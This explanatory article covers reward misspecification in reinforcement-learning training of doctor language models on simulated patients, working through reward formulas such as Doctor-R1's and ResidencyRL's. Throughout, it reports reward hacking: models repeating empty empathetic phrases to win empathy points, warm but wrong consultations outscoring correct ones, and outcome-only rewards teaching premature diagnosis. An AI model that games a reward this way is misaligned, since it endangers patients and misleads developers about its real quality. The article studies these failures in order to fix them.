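# Reward misspecification in training language models on simulated patients: empathy and fluency versus correct diagnosis

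## Training a language model as a doctor with simulated patients

A language model, here called the doctor model, can learn to conduct medical consultations by practising on simulated patients. A second language model, the patient simulator, plays the patient from a written case, and a third, the grader, scores the consultation. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then adjusts the doctor model so that it does more of whatever scored well. Developers want a doctor model that asks the right questions, finds the disease and treats the patient decently. No program can measure all of that directly, so training maximises a substitute score, the proxy reward.

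A grader can score a dangerous consultation above a correct one, as in this invented case. A 58-year-old man who is having a heart attack writes that he has had indigestion since dinner. One doctor model thanks him for getting in touch, sympathizes, explains acid reflux in plain words, suggests an antacid and smaller meals, and invites him to write again in the morning. Another asks whether the pain spreads to his arm and whether he is sweating. When he says yes to both, it replies that this is probably a heart attack and he must call an ambulance now. Suppose the grader can award two points each for empathy, plain language, practical advice, follow-up and correct diagnosis. The first consultation loses only the points for diagnosis and earns eight out of ten, although it could kill the man. The second earns two for diagnosis, two for plain language and perhaps one for advice, for a total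 of five.

### Why developers train on conversations

Language models do very well on medical examination questions, which supply the relevant facts. In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) measured how well models diagnose when they have to collect the facts themselves. They gave seven models 1,000 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each in two forms. In one, the model received the whole file at once, with every test result and image. In the other, it received a single sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming, and had up to fifty turns to question a simulated patient and order tests before naming a diagnosis. With partly correct diagnoses counted as successes, every model's success rate was lower when it had to gather the facts, by 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna, which did best on complete files at 83.9%, fell to 47.4%.

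Some of that drop should be discounted, because a complete file contains results that may nearly name the disease, and the seven models did not include the larger reasoning models. But a second experiment suggests that questioning is the main weakness. Ravenda and colleagues took the interviews conducted by the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, removed its diagnosis and asked the other models to make the diagnosis instead. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, so it could interpret the evidence reasonably well when another model had asked the questions.

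One common form of this failure is what doctors call premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before gathering the facts that could overturn it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia at the first step, without ordering a blood test, and so missed an acute leukaemia that a blood count would have revealed. Models often have the knowledge to reach the right diagnosis once they have enough evidence. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) went back to cases in which a model had stopped too early with a wrong answer, and supplied evidence up to the point where it was sufficient. Models then ranked the right disease first in 49.2 to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model. A related problem appears in single questions. When Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in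 *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice questions, five frontier models still picked one of the remaining answers 55 to 81% of the time.

Premature closure is most dangerous when the missing fact is a red flag, a symptom or circumstance that signals a dangerous condition. The sweating and arm pain of the man with "indigestion" are red flags, and he mentions them only if asked. A longer interview is not necessarily a more careful one. In the *Hx2Dx* cases, consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than those that ended in a correct one, and for most models they were slightly longer. Rewarding the number of questions would therefore miss the point, which is to ask questions that help distinguish one disease from another.

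### One training cycle

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training system built at Google. The training cycle starts with a patient case written by a language model. Each case gives the patient's age, temperament, symptoms, medical history, medicines and true diagnosis, along with a ranked list of alternative diagnoses a doctor should consider. The training set holds about 57,000 such cases.

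Once the consultation begins, the patient simulator can see the case and answers as that patient would. The doctor model sees only the conversation so far, which researchers call partial observability. It must infer the patient's true condition from the answers, which depend on both that condition and the questions it asks. An encounter can run to 60 messages. When the doctor model has gathered enough information, it submits a diagnosis, a ranked list of alternatives, a judgement of urgency, a treatment plan and a clinical note.

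The grader reads the transcript, these documents and the true diagnosis. It scores many qualities, from the treatment plan to the response to the patient's emotions. A formula combines the scores and any penalties, such as one for a missed red flag, into one number between −3 and 3. Liévin and colleagues compute that number once, for the whole encounter. Other designs also give scores during the encounter. *DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the doctor model a process reward after each turn for the quality of the conversation, and an outcome reward at the end for the diagnosis.

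The last step is the update, and both systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for it. The doctor model attempts the same case several times, say *K* times, and earns rewards *R*₁ to *R*ₖ. In the usual form of the method each attempt then receives an "advantage":

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the words in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the words in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. The group's scores provide the comparison, so training doesn't need a separate model to estimate what score to expect on the case.

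If four attempts at the heart attack case score 8 (warm and wrong), 7 (nearly as warm, also wrong), 5 (curt and right) and 4 (curt and wrong), the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. The one correct consultation therefore has an advantage of roughly −0.6, and the update makes the model less likely to produce it. If all four attempts miss the heart attack, each loses the same two points. Subtracting the average cancels that loss, so the attempts' advantages depend only on manner. On cases too hard for the doctor model, a reward that adds up points therefore teaches it only bedside manner.

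A reward given only at the end of the encounter also does not distinguish questions that changed the decision from those that wasted time, and standard GRPO applies the same score to every word of the encounter, as Murphy and Saenz (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*.

### Misspecified rewards and hacked rewards

Reward misspecification is a fault in the reward, which ranks some worse behaviour above some better behaviour. The ten-point score is misspecified because it gives the worse consultation with the heart attack patient an eight and the better one a five. This would be true even if no model were ever trained on it. Reward hacking happens during training, when a model raises its proxy reward without improving what the reward stands for, or while making that worse. The model need not intend to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scored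 well. If warm but wrong consultations score well, the model produces more of them.

Misspecification and reward hacking require different evidence. Researchers can look for misspecification before training by writing pairs of consultations and checking which one in each pair the reward ranks higher. To find hacking, they have to choose a measure of quality that the reward did not include and compare the model's results on it before and after training. A misspecified reward may do little harm if the doctor model never produces the consultations that the reward misranks.

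Goodhart's law is much older than medical chatbots. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quote it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," and they measured the effect in language models. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement (the "gold" standard), trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences, and then trained a language model against the smaller ones. The gold score rose and then fell during training. For reinforcement learning it followed *d*(α − β log *d*), where *d* measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point and α and β are fitted constants. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the decline overoptimisation, where more proxy reward means less true reward. The 2022 experiment used general text prompts and no patients, but its warning that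 early improvement under a proxy does not guarantee later improvement still applies.

Murphy and Saenz tried something close to dropping empathy and style from the reward and scoring only the right decision. They trained a small medical model on three tasks (renewing prescriptions, working up acute symptoms, and adjusting doses) in which a program could check the final action exactly and each question carried a penalty. Training on this outcome alone often raised the average reward, but it also produced models that committed too early, sometimes after a single question, and that failed on rare high-risk cases. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on how heavily rare emergencies should weigh in an average, but care plainly got worse for some of the sickest patients even as the average reward rose. The simulated patients were fixed rules rather than language models, and the held-out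 set for acute symptoms contained only two high-risk cases, which limits the evidence.

### From AMIE to the reinforcement-learning systems

The forerunner of these systems is AMIE, a Google model described in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025). AMIE learned by self-play, with the same language model acting as doctor, patient, moderator and a critic given the true diagnosis. After each practice consultation, the critic gave advice and the doctor tried again with the same patient. AMIE then learned to imitate the improved dialogues through ordinary supervised training. Each round produced 11,686 dialogues covering 5,230 conditions.

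Tu and colleagues used a "proxy reward signal" differently from later researchers. Their signal was the correctness of the diagnosis, and they used it to filter out dialogues that didn't reach an accurate diagnosis from the training material. The critic also judged empathy, professionalism and coherence, but a high mark for empathy could not keep a dialogue with a wrong diagnosis in the training material. In a blinded study with 159 cases played by human actors, specialists rated their system, AMIE, above primary care physicians on 30 of 32 scales, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. Tu and colleagues note that AMIE wrote much longer replies than the physicians, which may explain part of its lead in empathy.

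However, a model that copies good dialogues learns what doctors tend to ask, but may not learn when to stop asking or what to do with a surprising answer. Feng, Wang and colleagues therefore used imitation only as a first stage, on 1,000 dialogues, and then trained the model with GRPO against a patient simulator (*Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Without the second stage, the model asked the most questions of any variant and its average score was 6.5% lower. The table draws on Liévin and colleagues' comparison of systems.

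| System | Year | Length of encounter in training | What the doctor model does | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 2025 | up to about 25 turns | talks | self-play, then imitation |
| DoctorAgent-RL (Feng and colleagues) | 2025 | up to 10 turns | talks | imitation, then GRPO |
| Doctor-R1 (Lai and colleagues) | 2025 | up to about 10 turns | talks | GRPO |
| Baichuan-M2 | 2025 | fragments of a dialogue | talks | reinforcement learning in several stages |
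| Baichuan-M3 | 2026 | about 21 turns on average, in four stages | talks, lists possible diagnoses, orders tests | a separate reward for each stage |
| ResidencyRL (Liévin and colleagues) | 2026 | up to 68 actions | talks, submits diagnosis, plan and notes | GRPO on the whole encounter |

The encounters have grown longer, and the doctor model now does more in them. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) adds specialist consultation and medical literature search, and lets the model defer instead of diagnosing. Each addition gives the grader more to score, so the proxy reward now covers more too.

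### What HealthBench and MAQuE measure

Much of the evidence about these models comes from two benchmarks. One of them, HealthBench, consists of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The model being tested receives an existing conversation and writes a reply, without interviewing anyone. A grader then checks the reply against a rubric, a list of criteria with weights between −10 and +10. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score is the sum of the points for all criteria that apply, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available. A reply that earns 12 of 20 available points but loses 4 for a fault scores 8/20, or 0.4.

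HealthBench has two kinds of criteria. Most belong to a single conversation and list what a good reply to that particular person would contain. A much smaller set, 34 according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), consists of consensus criteria that recur across conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, using 35,028 conversation-specific criteria and 6,152 consensus criteria.

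*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) scores the two kinds of criteria separately. Rubric coverage measures how well a reply meets the conversation's own criteria, the same kind of checklist that rubric-based training rewards. Appropriateness measures how well it meets the physicians' consensus criteria, which were kept out of training. These criteria assess whether the reply gets the decision right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. A long reply can mention nearly everything on the checklist and still fail the consensus criteria.

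*The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAQuE, a benchmark that tests how well a model interviews patients. The model questions one of about 3,000 simulated patients for at most ten rounds. The patients can be vague, forgetful or upset, and they reveal a few facts at a time. The benchmark covers five areas: whether the interview leads to the right diagnosis, how much relevant information it uncovers, how coherent the dialogue is, how many questions and words it takes, and what the experience is like for the patient. The patient-experience area includes an empathy score, which a language model assigns. In the main comparison, GPT-5 makes the diagnosis from every interview, so differences in accuracy reflect the questions and not the interviewer's own medical knowledge.

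GPT-5 found the right diagnosis in 40% of cases from the patient's opening complaint alone and in 85% with the full file. It was right in 46 to 69% of cases when it worked from the tested models' interviews. Even the most thorough interviewer uncovered under 40% of the relevant facts. Empathy scores did not track these results. UltraMedical, a model tuned for medicine, had the highest empathy score (0.88 out of 1) but one of the lowest accuracies (54%), while GPT-5-Chat had 68% accuracy and an empathy score of 0.46. The models have different training histories, so this comparison cannot show that training for empathy reduces accuracy. Gong and colleagues suspect, however, that UltraMedical's empathy came from its reward design.

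## What a simulated patient can and cannot tell the trainer

A doctor model won't learn to ask a question unless asking it changes something, such as the patient's answer or mood, or the final score. Developers determine most of these effects when they design the simulated patient.

### Writing a patient

In Liévin and colleagues' system, a program first samples a patient's age, ethnicity and home town from United States statistics. It adds scores on the "Big Five", the personality traits that psychologists most often measure. A neurotic patient exaggerates symptoms and a disagreeable one challenges the doctor. A separate score for conversational effort, from 1 to 5, sets how long the patient's answers are, from single words to whole stories. The program then picks one of 81 presenting complaints, and a language model writes a medical history around it, using a published collection of diseases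 and their symptoms. Another model checks each case for contradictions, such as a diagnosis that is impossible at the patient's age, and repairs or discards the cases that have them.

The simulator follows a long list of rules about what the patient says. The patient's vocabulary matches their health literacy, so a patient who knows little medicine says "the little white heart pill" instead of "atenolol". The patient volunteers the main complaint and any worries, but gives background details such as medicines only when asked directly. If the doctor model asks several questions at once, the patient should answer only the first, in fewer than about 50 words. Before replying, the simulator checks its draft for eleven kinds of failure, including knowing more than the patient could know and being too cooperative. The simulator never receives the doctor model's private reasoning or the grader's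 rubric, which helps keep it from accidentally confirming the doctor model's hypotheses.

### The woman with swollen lips

One of these patients is Wendi, a 33-year-old office administrator whose lips began to swell late last night. She suspects an allergy, but she has no itching or hives and has eaten nothing new. She is polite and very reserved. Two weeks ago she started taking lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, for high blood pressure. ACE inhibitors sometimes cause angioedema, a deep swelling that can close the airway. The case file marks the prescription as critical hidden information, and she doesn't mention it in response to general questions about her medical history. If the doctor asks what medicines she takes, she says only "a blood pressure pill." She doesn't name the drug unless the doctor asks for its exact name or class.

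In the published consultation, the doctor model first checks that Wendi can breathe and swallow. It later asks whether she takes anything for blood pressure and, when she mentions a pill, asks its name. It then diagnoses angioedema caused by lisinopril, tells her to stop the drug and sends her to an emergency department where staff can watch her airway. Without the drug's name, an allergic reaction would have been the natural diagnosis, and she might have kept taking the drug that was making her lips swell.

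The transcript also shows that a simulator can be inconsistent in following its rules. When the doctor model asks about allergies and family swelling in one message, Wendi mentions only her penicillin allergy, as the rule requires. But when the doctor model asks in one message for the name of the pill and how long she has taken it, she answers both questions. The doctor model never asks about family swelling again, although its list of alternative diagnoses includes hereditary angioedema.

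### Rewards from the patient and rewards from the case file

A simulated patient can react immediately to the doctor model's tone, writing a shorter or more hostile message after a cold reply or sharing a worry after a kind one. But the patient does not get sicker when the doctor model misses something. If the model tells the man with "indigestion" to take an antacid, the simulator can write a grateful goodbye and end the encounter. Liévin and colleagues' simulator does not model the effects of treatment, and the doctor model never receives the results of the tests it orders. The grader substitutes for these consequences by comparing the diagnosis and plan with the case file.

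Some developers take the reward from the simulated person's own state instead. The clearest example comes from emotional support, not medicine. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a small language model to comfort simulated users with troubles such as academic stress or a quarrel. After every reply, the model playing the user reasons about how the reply made that user feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward is the last score divided by 100:

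*R* = *e*_T / 100

where *e*_T is the user's emotion score when the conversation ends. Each user has a goal and a hidden intention, so flattery alone need not raise the score. Still, the formula has no separate term for whether the reply was correct.

Training raised the model's average score from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 on a benchmark that used the same kind of simulated users. Praise and deep empathy became much more frequent, while advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare. Wang and colleagues consider this a success because they see advice and analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward kept the model from exploiting. That may be right for a person who wants comfort, but the man with the heart attack needs to be told to call an ambulance, and a reward based on his mood gives the model no reason to prefer that advice to sympathy. The experiment included no medical cases,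 so it can't show a loss of diagnostic accuracy, but it does show which behaviors such a reward encourages.

A patient's opinion of a doctor also depends heavily on the patient. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) had simulated GPT-4 patients rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence in the doctor and their willingness to follow the treatment and to come back. Some patients had instructions to hold a prejudice against the doctor. Most of the prejudices sharply reduced the patients' ratings, but the accuracy of a GPT-4 doctor, averaged over all of them, fell only from 52% to 51.3%. Patients who were convinced of their own diagnosis rated their confidence in the doctor 4.7 points lower. A reward based on such ratings would teach the doctor model to win over suspicious patients. Winning them over has some value, since a patient who distrusts the doctor may not take the medicine,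 but the ratings are a poor guide to whether the diagnosis was right.

In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues measured what the patient had learned, a more demanding measure of the patient's state. Their chatbot explains a hospital discharge note to a simulated patient, who then takes a multiple-choice test on the note, and the test result determines the reward. Warmth alone earns little reward because the patient needs facts from the note to pass. The chatbot's replies averaged 169 tokens (words or pieces of words) early in training and 31 by the end, and its language became easier to read.

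But facts outside the test add nothing to the reward, and some of the facts that disappeared matter. In one example, a patient with a double lung transplant asks when to return to the hospital. Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot listed fever, breathlessness, severe bleeding, chest pain, palpitations and several other signs. Afterwards it mentioned only a temperature of 101 °F or higher and "any signs of infection". Jang and colleagues call the loss of information minimal. Later turns might supply the rest, but chest pain and severe bleeding are red flags, and a patient who leaves after the short answer won't have heard about them. The study's measure of medical content divides the number of topics covered by the logarithm of the reply's length, so it favours short replies and can't establish that the loss is minimal. In a test with people, students who learned from the chatbot scored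 0.719 on average, against 0.650 for those taught by non-experts and 0.750 for those taught by an expert. With only four or five students in each group, the ranking could easily be due to chance.

Rewards based on the case file avoid the central problem, because a grader with the file can penalize the doctor model for recommending the antacid even if the patient was grateful. But these rewards depend on the file being correct. In Liévin and colleagues' system, one language model writes the file and another checks it, so if both make the same medical error, the doctor model is trained to repeat it.

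### Believable patients and real ones

Most evidence on simulator quality consists of ratings by professionals who read the conversations or try them out. In *AgentClinic*, three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, rated 20 dialogues and gave the patients an average of 6.7 out of 10 for realism. They complained that the patients talked too much and repeated the doctor's questions. Liévin and colleagues report much higher realism, with clinicians judging 99 of 100 encounters realistic for both the trained and the untrained doctor model. But these patients came from cases designed by clinicians, while the training cases were written automatically. The researchers also dropped three of the 100 cases from their main comparison because the simulator had departed from its script. In *Coexistence of AI Nurse and AI-Simulated Patient in Nursing Education* (Koike and Majima, 2026), ten nursing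 teachers gave a simulated patient 90.3% overall and full marks for staying in its role.

A simulated patient can sound believable and still give a doctor more help than a real patient would. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare simulated and real patients in the same situation.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Clinical Case Simulation in Temporomandibular Disorder Education* (Rodrigues‐Pereira, Dias‐Calças and colleagues, 2025), 30 dental students each interviewed a real patient and ChatGPT-3.5 in writing, a month apart, without knowing which was which. They had to decide whether the pain came from a jaw disorder. ChatGPT gave 231 relevant pieces of information, against 167 from the real patients, and its answers were better organised. Students asked ChatGPT an average of 4.6 follow-up questions and the real patients 6.7, and the real patients had to rephrase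 their answers about twice as often. The simulated patient was therefore easier to interview, although ChatGPT-3.5 is an old model and newer ones may behave differently.

The results for diagnosis are harder to interpret. Students recognised the jaw disorder in 53.3% of interviews with the real patient and 20% of those with ChatGPT. For the toothache, the figures were 60% and 33.3%. The paper describes the difference as significant in one place and not significant in another. ChatGPT also played cases written by specialists, while the real patients described their own histories, so the two versions may have differed in difficulty. The study supports the claim that simulated patients give tidier answers, but not the claim that such answers lead to better diagnoses.

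A larger Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), tested whether simulated users predict how well real users do. It gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios of illness at home and asked them to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each consult one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever it liked, mostly internet searches. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group.

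Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with a language model instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated user with a language model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real user with a language model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

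The overestimate does more harm because simulated users' results hardly predicted which scenarios real users would find hard. When simulated users chose the right course of action ten percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real users did so only two to three points more often on average, and for two of the three models the margin of error reached zero. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' results. Simulated users also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

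The transcripts suggest why real users did worse. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them, and in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations or more, but many users left it out of their final answer.

This is the strongest evidence against trusting simulated patients, but it doesn't transfer directly to training a doctor model. The participants were acting out scenarios and were not ill. The models date from 2024 and had no special training in taking a history. The simulated user followed a short prompt, without the personalities and disclosure rules that Liévin and colleagues use. A more elaborate simulator might predict real users better, but its developers would have to show this with real users. A clinician's judgement that the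 transcripts look realistic would not be enough.

### Facts that the patient withholds

An over-cooperative patient hides poor questioning, because the doctor model gets the facts even when it doesn't ask the right questions. Schmidgall and colleagues saw signs of this when they changed only the model that played the patient. The same GPT-4 doctor reached the right diagnosis in 52% of cases with GPT-4 patients, 48% with GPT-3.5 patients and 46% with Mixtral patients. The GPT-4 patients tended to offer more information. Asked about recent infections such as a cold, one reported two colds in a row and added a stomach bug. A GPT-3.5 patient was more likely to answer no and repeat the wording of the question.

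A diagnosis score may reveal little about the interview that led to it. On ordinary cases, Liévin and colleagues' doctor model before training averaged 1.31 on a scale from 1 to 5 for asking about the patient's social circumstances and lifestyle, yet 86.4% of its diagnoses scored at least 4. Perhaps few of those cases depended on such facts, in which case the diagnosis score gave the model almost no incentive to ask about them.

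Wendi's case is designed to provide that reason. Suppose the doctor model attempts it four times under GRPO. If she named lisinopril in her first message, all four attempts would probably reach the right diagnosis, and their ranking would depend mostly on manner. If she withholds the name, the model tends to get the diagnosis right when it asks for the name and miss it when it doesn't, so the update makes the model more likely to ask.

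Liévin and colleagues wrote 5,000 cases that follow this pattern. The hidden fact may be a habit (drug use whose effects look like panic disorder), the exact name of a medicine, an exposure (travel to a region with malaria) or a detail of a symptom (a sudden, severe headache that points to bleeding around the brain). Each file records the fact, the question that gets the patient to reveal it, and the likely diagnoses with and without it. These cases make up 15% of the training mixture.

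A further 2% are adversarial cases, in which the patient works against the doctor model. Liévin and colleagues argue that earlier simulators, including the persona-driven PatientSim, were too cooperative, since real patients play down symptoms, hold back history and resist advice. One type of adversarial patient conceals an emergency by blaming his symptoms on something harmless and arguing against going to hospital. He gives way after one direct question at the mildest of three levels, but keeps up the deception for several turns at the hardest. The untrained doctor model failed to ask a critical question in 65.5% of held-out adversarial encounters, as scored by the automatic grader.

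Difficult patients are hard to simulate, partly because developers train language models to be agreeable. In *AgentClinic*, GPT-4 refused to act out an instructed gender bias in 25 of 215 dialogues. Concealing a fact also differs from not knowing that it matters. Many of the Oxford participants left out symptoms without any apparent wish to deceive, and the hidden-fact cases resemble this more than the adversarial ones do. Even in the hidden-fact cases, a doctor model can learn a fixed trigger more easily than it can learn to handle a real patient's vagueness, because it could ask every patient for the exact name of every pill.

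Making patients harder doesn't always make training better. Wang and colleagues also trained their model against more reserved users, who accepted its approach 33.1% of the time instead of 52.4%. The version that reasoned before each reply then scored 66.4 on the benchmark instead of 79.2, and the version that did not reason scored 19.8 instead of 61.7. Both also did worse when the test used the harder users. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reserved users gave too little feedback for the model to learn what worked. Training on a medical case can fail the same way. If Wendi hid the name of her pill so well that none of the four attempts found it, the update would have no successful question to strengthen.

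## How reward formulas weigh empathy against correct diagnosis

If one of four attempts gets the name of Wendi's pill, training will make the model more likely to ask the right question only if the reward formula scores that attempt higher than the other three. A formula that adds up several qualities also sets how much one makes up for another, for example how much kindness makes up for a wrong diagnosis. The published formulas for five doctor models trained on simulated patients differ widely in these trade-offs.

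### Doctor-R1 scores every turn

After each turn of a consultation, Doctor-R1's grader scores eight qualities from −5 to +5. The grader is Qwen3-8B, the same small language model from which the doctor model starts. Lai and colleagues chose these weights:

| Quality | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.0 | 16% |
| Reasoning | 1.0 | 16% |
| Medical accuracy | 1.0 | 16% |
| Information gathering | 0.8 | 13% |
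| Faithfulness (agreement with a doctor's reference reply) | 0.7 | 11% |
| Completeness | 0.7 | 11% |
| Empathy and clarity | 0.5 | 8% |
| Humility (admitting uncertainty) | 0.5 | 8% |

The reward for the turn is the weighted sum of the scores, divided by the largest sum possible:

*R*(turn) = Σ *w*ᵢ*S*ᵢ / (5 × 6.2)

Here *S*ᵢ is the score for a quality, *w*ᵢ is its weight, and 6.2 is the sum of the weights, so a perfect turn gets a reward of 1. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a woman who may have a narrowed kidney artery refuses a scan for privacy reasons and asks for an alternative. The doctor model asks sensible questions about her kidneys but ignores her request. It gets 4 for safety, reasoning, accuracy, faithfulness and humility, 3 for information gathering and completeness, and 2 for empathy. The weighted sum is 22.3, and dividing it by the maximum of 31 gives the reported reward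 of 0.719.

Before doing any of this arithmetic, the program checks whether a veto applies, which would replace the whole score with a penalty. A negative safety score makes the reward −1, whatever the other scores are. If safety isn't negative but reasoning or accuracy is, the reward is −0.75. In another published example, a patient with a slipped disc has severe pain that medicines haven't relieved. The doctor model suggests seeing a specialist about injections and asks about numbness and weakness in the legs. It doesn't ask about bladder or bowel trouble, a red flag for pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine. The grader gives it 4 for accuracy but −3 for safety. The weighted sum alone would have produced a reward of about +0.30, but the veto makes it −1.

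The veto has no effect on a score of exactly zero, so the formula can give a warm turn a higher reward than an accurate one. With invented scores, a warm turn that gets 0 for reasoning and accuracy and 5 for everything else has a reward of 21/31, or 0.68. An accurate turn that gets 5 for safety, reasoning, accuracy and faithfulness and 0 for everything else has a reward of 18.5/31, or 0.60.

This example is somewhat contrived, because a reply with no credit for accuracy would rarely agree perfectly with a doctor's reference reply. If the warm turn's faithfulness also drops to 0, its reward falls to 0.56, below the other turn's. Empathy alone can't offset much, since raising it from 0 to 5 adds only 0.08 to the reward, half of what the same rise in accuracy adds. The warm turn scores higher because it also appears complete, modest and inquisitive.

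A real medical error should score below zero, since the accuracy scale runs from −5 for severely inaccurate to +5 for perfectly accurate. The protection therefore works only if the grader notices the error and gives it a negative score. If the grader gives the warm turn −1 for accuracy, the reward is −0.75. If it gives a lenient 0, the reward is 0.68, a far larger change than any difference in empathy could produce.

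The grader's instructions can also cause the veto to penalize good advice. They list recommending specific medications, along with giving an incorrect diagnosis, among the reasons for a safety score of −5. Recommending an antacid to the man with "indigestion" would probably trigger the veto, as it should, but so might advising him to chew an aspirin while he waits for the ambulance. The empathy score has a similar but smaller problem. The instructions reserve the top score for simple, reassuring language and the bottom score for language likely to increase the patient's anxiety. Telling the man that he is probably having a heart attack will make him anxious, however kindly the doctor model says it, so a correct diagnosis could lower the empathy score.

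Early in training, Lai and colleagues saw the doctor model sometimes exploit the empathy score by repeating empathetic statements that carried little information. The team read about 50 high-scoring transcripts a day, adjusted the veto and the weights, and reports that later reviews confirmed the fix. They give no counts from before or after, but the published weights give this behavior little reward. A turn that scores 5 for safety, empathy and humility and 0 for everything else gets only 0.32.

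### Ten turn rewards and one diagnosis

When the consultation ends, the grader gives the diagnosis 1 if it matches the correct one, 0.5 if it is partly correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lai and colleagues do not specify how they combine this outcome reward with the process rewards from up to ten turns, though that choice could matter more than all the weights in the table.

Suppose every turn earns 0.60 and a correct diagnosis adds 1. One consultation reaches the right diagnosis in five turns, and another reaches the wrong one in ten. If training adds up the turn rewards, the correct consultation earns 3 + 1 = 4 and the wrong one earns 6. If training averages the turn rewards before adding the diagnosis reward, the correct consultation earns 1.6 and the wrong one 0.6. Training could also keep each turn's reward separate and add the diagnosis reward only to the last turn. The question that uncovered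 the decisive fact would then receive none of the reward for the diagnosis it made possible. Nobody can work out how much a correct diagnosis is worth in Doctor-R1 without knowing which method the developers used.

Doctor-R1 also stores turns with high rewards in a library and adds two of them to the doctor model's prompt when a similar situation comes up. To pick candidates, it adds half of a turn's stored reward to a measure of how similar the situations are. A turn that the reward formula overrates can therefore do harm twice, once through the training update and again as an example in the prompt.

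### ResidencyRL scores the whole encounter

Liévin and colleagues use this formula for the encounter's reward:

*R* = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 intake + 1/9 style) − penalties

Each of the six parts has a value from 0 to 1. Nearly all of them are ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, which the formula converts by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. Management covers urgency, tests, treatment and follow-up. Intake covers the patient's symptoms, medicines, lifestyle and exposures. Communication covers building a relationship, gathering information and responding to emotions. Style covers natural questioning, not repeating questions and ending the conversation well. A perfect diagnosis is worth 0.67 points, perfect management 1 point, and a perfect score on each of the other parts 0.33 points.

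Communication and style together therefore have the same weight as diagnosis. Suppose, again with invented scores, that two encounters have the same ratings for management, documentation and intake, and no penalties. An encounter with a completely wrong diagnosis and full marks for communication and style would earn the same reward as one with a perfect diagnosis and the lowest marks for both.

But the management ratings would rarely be the same, because the grader compares the plan with the case file. Sending a man with a heart attack home with an antacid gets the urgency and treatment wrong as well as the diagnosis. A consultation that scores zero on both diagnosis and management can earn at most 1.33 points from the other four parts, while one with a correct diagnosis and a perfect plan earns at least 1.67 in total. In such a case the formula ranks the two consultations correctly, unlike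 the ten-point score in the opening example of the man with "indigestion".

The doctor model can more easily make up for a wrong diagnosis with points from other categories when its plan is still nearly right. If it decides that Wendi has an allergic reaction, it may still send her to the emergency department and arrange follow-up, without telling her to stop the lisinopril. If that plan scores 0.7 out of 1, the model loses 0.67 points for diagnosis and 0.30 for management, or 0.97 in total. Communication, style and documentation are together worth 1.00, just enough to offset the loss.

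### Penalties and vetoes

ResidencyRL's penalties can make such trades much less attractive. ResidencyRL deducts 2 points for inventing clinical information, 3 for recommending a contraindicated action (one that is dangerous for the patient), and 1 for other safety violations. The total deduction is capped at 3 points.

The reward also drops by 3 points for missing a red flag, 3 points for judging a case less urgent than it is, and 2 points for leaving out a critical screening question, but only in the adversarial cases, which make up 2% of the training mix. In the other 98%, a missed red flag lowers the reward only through the ordinary ratings, unless the grader also finds a contraindicated action or uses the catch-all penalty. An ordinary case of a heart attack that feels like indigestion would fall in that 98%.

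A 3-point penalty resembles a veto, since no encounter that receives it can end above zero. But the penalty is subtracted from the score, while Doctor-R1's veto replaces the score. This matters because GRPO compares each attempt with the group average. If all four attempts at an adversarial case miss the red flag, the shared 3-point loss cancels out, and the warmest of the four dangerous consultations gets a positive advantage. With a veto on the whole consultation, all four would score −1 and get zero advantage, so warmth would not be rewarded, though neither rule would teach the model to ask the question it missed.

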